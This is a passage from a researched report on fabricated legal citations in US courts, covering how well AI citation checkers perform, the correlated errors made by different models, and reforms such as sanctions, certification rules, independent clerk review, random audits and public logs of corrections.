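| 66 (unchecked GPT-5.1 drafts) | 55 / 374 | 13% | 41 / 60 | 41% |
| 10 (an assumed rate for all filings) | 8 / 396 | 2% | 6 / 63 | 9% |

These figures are rough, since one citation can receive several flags and real filings contain a different mix of errors. But precision would fall with any checker that sometimes flags genuine citations.

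If 1% of citations are false, a clerk checking 90 citations in a contested motion would get about 36 flags from GPT-5 or about six from Claude Code. On average, either set would include less than one real error. Even so, the software could save her a lot of time. Checking six flags at five minutes each would take half an hour, compared with seven and a half hours for all 90 citations.

Keeping a reviewer's attention on the flags is difficult. If nine out of ten are wrong, the prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer will start dismissing them too quickly. Long lists can also put readers off. UC Davis School of Law's *Law Student Research Corner* describes running one short memo through two commercial tools. Westlaw's Quick Check suggested nine sources, while Lexis's Document Analysis made 93 recommendations, which the writer found overwhelming. Those were suggestions for further reading,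 not warnings of errors, but a busy clerk might react to warnings in the same way.

A clerk may also assume that a case the software didn't flag has no errors. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors in the test, and a clerk who opens only the flagged cases will miss those too.

Separating the flags by type would help. A clerk with Westlaw can find out in a minute whether a case exists, and citing one that doesn't is a serious error. She could reasonably leave most flags about page numbers until last.

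### Can a model judge whether a case supports a claim?

In the Princeton test, the models had to find the right opinion before they could read it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested only the reading by giving each model a full opinion and one claim about it. They used 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitated the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that ...)". Of the 3,396 claims, a quarter were supported by the opinion, half contradicted it and a quarter were about something not in it.

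The best of the seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, classified 81% correctly. Gemini's score may be a little inflated, because the researchers also used it to build the test. The most dangerous mistake for a court is to accept a false claim as supported, which the models did with 3.5% to 19% of the false claims.

On average, they wrongly accepted only 4.3% of the claims that contradicted the opinion, but 15.4% of those with no basis in it. The false claims that were hardest to catch mentioned a relevant precedent that did not appear in the opinion. This is worrying because AI fabrications typically put a plausible precedent in the wrong place.

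Some of the mistakes came from models using legal knowledge that wasn't in the opinion. In one example, a court upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, and the claim being checked described the case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Most models marked the claim as supported, which the researchers count as an error because those words appear nowhere in the opinion. A judge probably wouldn't mind, since the description is legally accurate. But a model that fills in missing facts from memory will sometimes get them wrong.

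The models accepted 97.8% of genuine claims. This is far better than in the Princeton test, and suggests that a checker works best when it has the right opinion and a clearly stated claim. Sentences in real briefs are often vaguer, and one sentence may cite several cases for different parts of an argument.

### Does the checker share the drafter's blind spots?

Software can check whether a case exists by searching a database, without relying on a language model's memory or judgement. A checker that does rely on them is less independent. In *Noland*, Mostafavi used AI programs to look for errors in his brief, but it still contained 21 fabricated quotations.

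Demir and Canbaz's results show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, three or more of the seven models would have misjudged about 50 claims, given each model's error rate. Three or more misjudged 290. All seven got the same eight claims wrong, when almost none would be expected if mistakes were independent, so some errors are hard for every model, as some are for every human reviewer.

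The researchers suggest combining several models, since at least one usually gets a hard claim right. A majority vote would not have helped much, because at least four models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), while Gemini alone was wrong on about 3%. Flagging a claim whenever any model marked it false would have missed no more than eight of the 2,547 false claims, but it could have flagged up to 15% of the genuine ones. Because errors are rare in real filings, most flags there would be false alarms.

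None of this directly measures how well a model checks its own drafts, which matters because courts have begun testing systems that both write and check. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a trial of Learned Hand, which drafts orders and research memos for judges, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Judges have mostly used the system for civil cases so far, though documents CalMatters obtained suggest it could expand to criminal ones. Riverside County's court is also testing an AI tool.

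CalMatters reports that Learned Hand runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many lawyers and litigants draft with the same companies' models, so the court's system may miss errors that those models made. Hoodline (2026) reports that Learned Hand advertises built-in citation checks and has a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court. No error rates for those checks appear to be public. Checking software also helps only if people use it routinely. Judge Wingate's chambers had cite-checking software when it issued an order that cited an invented case.

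### The products lawyers can buy

Commercial checkers differ mainly in how much of the checking they attempt. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI uses OpenAI's models to extract citations from a brief and compares them with CourtListener. In a test by LawSites, reported in *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), it flagged all the fake cases in the *Mata* filing. That is encouraging, but those are the most famous fake cases in American law, and the tool does not check statutes.

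Clearbrief also compares each sentence with its source and gives a low score where the source does not seem to support it. According to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), the reviewer can record why she ignored a warning, so a supervising partner can see her reasons as well as her signature. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Edge Quick Check* analyzes quotations, and a lawyer can also run it on an opponent's brief.

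Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists two checkers that are currently free and another that starts at $19.99 per document. She advises lawyers to ask how accurate a product is and which databases it searches, but her survey gives no accuracy figures. No systematic independent test of these products seems to exist, though BriefCatch and Filevine each tested their own.

*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) tested AI research tools from Lexis and Westlaw, not citation checkers. Its results are outdated, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

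LLRX also gives a reason to be cautious about vendors' promises. In 2024, LexisNexis published a post on how its AI delivered "hallucination-free" linked citations. It later changed "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph. A lawyer who had quoted that paragraph to explain his reliance on the tool was still fined $3,500. Nobody outside the companies has measured how well citation checkers work, so their buyers have even less evidence to judge them by.

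### Who can look up the cases

Checking software can only compare a citation with material it can open. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds all of them. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers may charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener does not show whether a precedent is still good law. Clearbrief can recognize a Westlaw citation, but the user must have access to Westlaw and upload the case by hand.

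Better models partly make up for the gaps in CourtListener. Of the 132 genuine test citations without a match there, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them in other ways, for example by finding another court's ruling that cited the same case. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself instead of its Westlaw number, which can show that the case exists but doesn't check the number in the citation.

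Self-represented litigants have the most to gain from free checking. Since May 2026, they have been able to connect Claude to CourtListener and ask it to verify their citations (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*). This should catch many invented cases before they reach a court. It will help less with obscure trial rulings that only Westlaw holds, so a litigant who gets no match may delete a real citation or keep a fake one.

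The same gap could cause problems if courts screened filings automatically. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest that courts try screening at or before filing, so that clerks spend less time chasing false citations. Software that searched only free databases would flag some genuine cases, and a litigant without Westlaw would have trouble proving they exist. A court that already pays for Westlaw or Lexis could avoid much of this by connecting its checker to that service, if the publisher allowed it.

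Canadians can look up cases for free on CanLII, a non-profit database that covers every Canadian jurisdiction and has most decisions since 2001. One Ontario tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American court could not fairly say the same to someone without a subscription to a legal database. CanLII does not let AI agents search it, though, so Canadians still have to look up each case themselves.

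## Which changes to procedure would catch more?

A false citation reaches a signed ruling only if somebody puts it into a draft and everyone who later handles the draft misses it. A new procedure can reduce the number of false citations that enter drafts, help each reviewer miss fewer of them, make reviewers less dependent on each other, or save reviewers time. Few of the measures courts have tried or considered do more than one of these.

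| Measure | What it mainly changes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Errors entering | The lawyer at fault, and the court that holds the hearing |
| Certification and disclosure | Errors entering | Every filer |
| Guidance for judges and their staff | Errors entering from chambers | Chambers |
| Copies of cited cases, or links to them | Later reviewers' workload and miss rates | The filer |
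| Judges writing their own orders | Errors entering through proposed orders | Chambers |
| A second clerk who can't see the first one's work | Dependence | Chambers |
| Random audits | Knowledge of how often the whole chain fails | The court system |
| A public log of corrections | Knowledge of who catches what | Court staff, and judges' reputations |

### Sanctions

Judges have fined lawyers over false citations since *Mata*, and the fines have grown. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government. That December a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic". Courts can also order lawyers to pay their opponents' legal fees, which can be larger than the fines.

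*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) lists more than forty cases in which federal courts sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11. Because the cases keep coming, Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) does show a rise, from 207 American decisions involving lawyers in 2025 to 361 in 2026 by early October. The apparent fall in Charlotin's worldwide figures during 2026 is too uncertain to attribute to sanctions.

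Sanctions may still have some effect even though the count is rising, because lawyers were also using AI more. TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI in their daily work, up from 31% a year earlier. That is a 2.2-fold increase, and if cases continue at the same pace, the 2026 total will also be about 2.2 times the 2025 total. The match is partly luck, since the survey is only one sample and judges have probably become better at spotting false citations. Still, it suggests that the number of cases per user stayed roughly level while fines went up. Sanctions may have prevented a steeper rise in cases, but there is no clear sign that cases per user fell.

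Even a direct warning does not stop some lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a case in which counsel submitted more than half of the fabricated citations after learning of the problem.

A rough calculation suggests why fines alone might not get lawyers to check their citations. Checking a brief with 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, or $750 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. At the error rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, about 87% of unchecked briefs of that length would contain a false citation, if the errors were independent. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check saves money on average unless courts catch and fine more than about 17% of the lawyers who file briefs with false citations. Nobody knows the real share. The calculation leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and suspension, which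 probably worry most lawyers more than the fine does. It also doesn't apply to lawyers who don't know that chatbots invent cases.

Courts also excuse many false citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that responded to one lawyer's false citations with only a reminder to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton dissented because he wanted sanctions. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000, and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 cases on federal dockets in the same quarter. The two totals probably cover different cases, but dividing the penalties by the number of cases gives less than $700 per case.

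One reason is that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allows Rule 11 sanctions only for bad faith when a judge rather than an opponent raises the problem. In *United States v. Cohen*, David Schwartz filed a motion with three fictitious cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had sent him. Schwartz assumed that another lawyer had found them. The judge called this "extreme carelessness" at most and imposed no sanction. So a lawyer in that region can escape punishment by showing that he honestly relied on a colleague, even though such reliance lets errors through.

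A Delaware ruling raises a similar problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility. Sparing that lawyer gives local lawyers less reason to refuse a brief that arrives too late to check, even if it seems humane.

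Rodriguez would drop the bad-faith requirement. For hallucinated material, he would also end Rule 11's safe harbour, which gives a filer 21 days to withdraw a document before an opponent can ask the court for sanctions. Ending it could remove a reason for lawyers to correct mistakes quickly, but judges could preserve that incentive by reducing the penalty for anyone who does.

Liu and colleagues rightly object that sanctions are reactive and uneven, and fining a lawyer does not correct a ruling that has already gone wrong. But a duty to check has little effect if people who ignore it face no consequences.

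### Certification and disclosure

Many judges have tried to prevent false citations by requiring filers to disclose their use of AI, certify that they checked the results, or both. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certification for every brief. Under its proposed Rule 32.3, quoted in Texas Lawbook, a lawyer would have had to certify either that no generative AI had helped draft the document or that a human had reviewed all generated text "for accuracy", including citations and legal analysis.

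The Texas Lawbook commentary called the proposal largely redundant and warned that it could start side disputes over who had used what. The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, objected to making lawyers reveal that they had used AI and suggested having them certify only the review. It also thought the rule ignored how teams of lawyers work. Westlaw had just added an AI feature to its ordinary research service, and a lawyer who signs a brief may not know whether a colleague used it.

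The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule amendment on AI use on June 12, 2024, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court said that existing rules already required careful checking and that "I used AI" would be no excuse.

They were right that they could punish false citations without a new rule. The same court fined Heather Hersh in *Fletcher*, and *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites that ruling as evidence that existing duties suffice for sanctions. But the power to punish careless lawyers doesn't necessarily make them check. In *Fletcher*, less than two years after the court dropped its proposal, Elrod wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", as The Criterion AI reports, though a certificate might not have changed that either.

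Several local courts in Florida had issued differing orders that required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. On May 28, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these with one sentence in the statewide rule on signatures (*In re*, 2026). Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A judge who finds otherwise can, after notice and a hearing, impose penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require their own AI disclosures or certificates.

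This is better than the Fifth Circuit's draft because it covers a false citation whether a chatbot, a blogger or a lawyer made it up, and because it avoids arguments over which software counts as AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many judges' orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. Read literally, such an order could cover tools that lawyers have used for years.

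The Florida promise is also stricter than the one next to it, in which a signer vouches for the grounds of a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualification, so an honest mistake about whether a case exists seems to breach the rule, though judges don't have to punish the mistake.

The Florida rule may also miss real cases that don't support the lawyer's claim, since these might still count as "accurately cited". Texas has proposed clearer wording, under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). It is also unclear whether the Florida rule covers proposed orders, which a lawyer writes but the judge signs.

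A new California law requires lawyers to tell the court when they used generative AI for a document they submit. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), also bars court papers from containing any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified". The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes an earlier, tougher version that would have banned citations the attorney had not "personally read and verified", the same words the California Court of Appeal uses. The final law leaves out "read", so a lawyer could argue that confirming a case's existence in a database is enough. That would let many misattributed citations through.

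The disclosure duty may help less than its supporters hope. If 69% of lawyers use these tools daily, most filings could soon carry the same notice, and a clerk would learn little from it about which briefs to distrust. The lawyers most likely to skip the check may also skip the notice. Captain Compliance cites a report that California's State Bar accused one lawyer of ignoring a standing order that required disclosure. Still, disclosure takes the filer only one sentence, and requiring it makes hiding AI use a breach in itself.

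No study seems to have measured whether any certification or disclosure rule reduces false citations. The nearest evidence comes from the psychology experiments, in which a general pledge didn't help people find cancers but accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias. That favours Florida's specific promise over a general certificate. Florida and California will allow a useful comparison in 2027, because one bars local disclosure rules and the other requires disclosure statewide. Researchers would need to search samples of filings in both states themselves, because a new rule may also make judges look harder and find more false citations.

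### The burden on people without lawyers

Florida's amendment applies in full to self-represented litigants, who may have no way to confirm a case that is available only on Westlaw or Lexis. California's ban on unverified citations applies to attorneys, while people without lawyers are still covered by the older, general certification.

Liu and colleagues argue that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access to case law, self-represented people may stop using AI. Hiring a lawyer could then become cheaper and less risky than using a chatbot, and AI would lose much of its promise for people who can't afford a lawyer.

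This is a strong argument against heavy penalties, but a weaker one against the duty itself. Investigating an invented case takes the other side just as much work no matter who filed it, and they may not have a lawyer either. Courts can keep the duty and make it easier to meet. Liu and colleagues recommend adding warnings about AI and instructions for checking citations to the self-help materials that courts already publish. A clerk's office could also look up a few citations on the court's Westlaw account, if the contract allows it. Judges could then reserve penalties for people who had help available and ignored it.

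### Guidance for judges and their staff

Rules about filings do not address errors that start in chambers. The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes it as "general, non-technical suggestions". Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI generates, avoid delegating decisions to it, take "extreme caution" with novel legal questions, and consider whether to disclose their use. The guidance encourages but does not require courts to define which tasks staff may use approved tools for.

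The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify who in chambers should do the verifying, or how a judge can tell that someone has done it. A suggestion would hardly have stopped the intern who worked on the CorMedix opinion, who had ignored an outright ban. Binding rules would be hard to write for chambers that differ so much in staff and workload, but that difficulty only justifies starting with guidance, not stopping there. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own AI policy. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that required AI training for judges.

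California's legislature considered going further in an earlier version of SB 574, which would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped with a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on judges' use of AI. Under the existing standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material, "including any material prepared on their behalf by others". That could cover a proposed order that a lawyer drafted with a chatbot.

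### Copies and links

A court could require filers to attach every case they cite, or link each citation to the opinion. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, mentions a "Hyperlink Rule" of this kind as an experiment courts might try.

Such a rule would make the filer find each case before linking to it, which should expose most inventions before anyone else sees the brief. Opposing counsel, the clerk and the judge could then open each opinion with one click instead of searching for it. Most of the work would fall to the filer, who chose the cases. If a search takes a minute, the filer of a 30-citation brief would spend perhaps half an hour and save the three readers up to an hour and a half between them.

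TypeLaw, which sells software that adds the links, claims that linking verifies that a source exists. That is true only if the link leads to the right case, so someone still has to compare the name in the citation with the name of the linked case. Westlaw and Lexis have both linked to the wrong case. If a program linked Marriage of Twigg to People v. Mozingo, the link would make the citation look sounder.

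Copies can also be fabricated. When the judge in *Mata* demanded the missing opinions, the lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had written. A link to an independent database is therefore safer than a document that the filer provides. Neither a link nor a copy proves that the case supports the claim. A rule could also require filers to highlight the passage they rely on, so that reviewers could read it in a minute instead of searching through forty pages.

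No one appears to have tested a rule requiring court filings to link to the cases they cite. Wingate's staff must now print every case they cite, but he has published no results. A link requirement would again be hardest on litigants without a subscription to a legal database. A fair rule would accept links to any free site and let these litigants mark a case as unavailable, so the clerk would know which few citations to look up.

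### Judges writing their own orders

In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court barred the parties' lawyers from drafting the replacement order. Courts could do the same for every ruling on a contested question of law. A lawyer's invented case would then get into an order only if someone in chambers copied it there, whereas now the lawyer can write it into the draft that the judge signs.

Writing their own rulings would take chambers more time. Suppose a judge rules on 136 contested motions a year, as in the earlier estimate, and a clerk needs ten more hours to write a ruling than to edit a lawyer's draft. If lawyers currently draft all those rulings, the change would take 1,360 hours a year, or about a third of two clerks' combined working hours. A state judge with no clerk could not make this change.

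Drafting rulings in chambers would not guarantee accurate orders either. Judge Luna's ruling in *H. C.* repeated an invented case from a brief, and the worst errors in the Mississippi order came from a clerk. No evidence shows whether rulings drafted in chambers contain fewer false citations than those that lawyers draft.

A version that takes less work would get much of the benefit. Lawyers could still draft the dates, deadlines and relief but leave out the legal reasoning, so the order about the dog would have had no place for Twigg. Someone in chambers would have to add any case the judge wanted to cite, and would probably open it first.

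### A fourth reviewer, or an independent third?

When a false citation gets through, an institution's natural response is to add another reviewer. Using Swain and Guttmann's formulas, an institution can compare adding a reviewer with making one of its existing reviewers independent.

Three highly dependent reviewers with 10% miss rates let through about 30 errors in 1,000. A fourth with the same dependence misses 55% of those, which leaves 17. If the court instead keeps three reviewers and makes the last one independent, 5.5 errors get through (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1). The court would have to add three dependent reviewers to the original three to do better.

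The answer changes if the reviewers are less dependent to begin with.

| Dependence | Errors per 1,000 with three reviewers | After adding a fourth, equally dependent | After making one of the three independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 5.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| High | 30 | 17 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The chance that a dependent reviewer repeats a colleague's miss is *c*. Adding another dependent reviewer multiplies the number of missed errors by *c*. Making an existing reviewer independent multiplies it by *N*/*c*, where *N* is that reviewer's own miss rate. Independence therefore catches more errors when *N* is less than *c* squared. With a 10% miss rate, independence is better if dependent reviewers repeat each other's misses more than about 32% of the time.

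The known failures in courts are all cases in which everyone missed the error, so they would suggest heavy dependence between reviewers even if a second reviewer usually caught what the first missed. A court could estimate *c* by giving two clerks the same practice draft with planted errors and calculating the share of the first clerk's misses that the second also misses.

A judge could make the second clerk's review more independent by withholding the first clerk's notes and any marks showing that a citation had passed. For the cited cases that decide the outcome, the second clerk could read each opinion and write down the holding before looking at the draft's description of it. Wingate now requires an independent second review, though he doesn't say in his letter whether the second clerk can see the first one's notes.

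The evidence for hiding the first reviewer's notes from the second is thin, since doing so did not clearly help English screening centres find more cancers. It also can't help when an error is hard for any reviewer to spot, or when a judge has only one clerk, as some do. But it costs much less than another salary. It mostly requires the second clerk to spend time opening the cited cases, which a second check has to include anyway to be worth much.

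### Random audits

Every measure so far is meant to stop errors, but courts can't tell whether any of them works without knowing how many errors get through. They could estimate that number with a random audit, in which someone outside the judge's chambers picks a small share of rulings each month and does a full cite check on them, whether or not anyone has complained.

If the federal trial courts audited 2% of their rulings on contested motions, they would check about 1,840 rulings a year, based on 677 judgeships with 136 such rulings each per year. That is more than the roughly 1,500 needed for a useful estimate. At 20 citations per ruling and 15 minutes per citation, the audit would need fewer than five full-time clerks nationwide.

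An audit of this size would miss 98% of the bad rulings and deter few lawyers. If a 2% audit of filings were the only way to catch the lawyer with the unchecked 30-citation brief, the fine would have to reach about $43,000 before checking became the cheaper choice. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studied the lawyers behind these filings at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention, but few judges would impose one for a first mistake.

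If Florida audited rulings before and after changing its rules, it could measure whether the error rate had moved without relying on how many errors people happened to notice. Random selection also gives a large firm's brief and a prisoner's petition the same chance of being checked, which they don't have when reviewers check only what they find suspicious.

Judges may see outside auditors as a threat to their independence. Auditors could address this concern by checking only whether sources exist, are quoted accurately and support the claims they are cited for, and by publishing error rates for whole courts without naming judges. They would still have to tell the parties about any error that might matter, ideally while there is time to appeal.

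### Public logs of corrections

A statute requires the Administrative Office to publish yearly statistics on sanctions against lawyers in bankruptcy cases, but the office collects nothing similar for other federal cases. Roberts proposes that Congress extend this requirement to AI-related sanctions in all federal cases. He argues that without such data nobody can tell whether larger fines or disclosure orders work, and that the bankruptcy reports have not interfered with judges' independence.

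His proposal would cost little to carry out, but it would record only punishments. It would omit the CorMedix opinion, because the judge withdrew it and no court sanctioned anyone. It would also omit a brief that a lawyer quietly corrected after a call from the other side.

A log of corrections would cover more. When a court withdrew or amended a ruling because of a false source, its clerk's office would record the original text, the change, the date and who found the error. The office could do this in minutes. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit depended on luck to see what the first version contained. With a log, readers could look it up.

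Judges who dislike publicity may correct fewer errors, or call them clerical. A court could reduce that temptation by requiring an entry for every substantive change, whatever the cause, so that an entry is not an accusation. Some judges would probably still be reluctant.

The column naming who found the error may be the most valuable, since Charlotin's database doesn't seem to have it. If opposing counsel find most of the false citations in signed rulings, courts have good reason to send the parties a draft before signing, but sending it to the same lawyers would do little good if outsiders find most of them.
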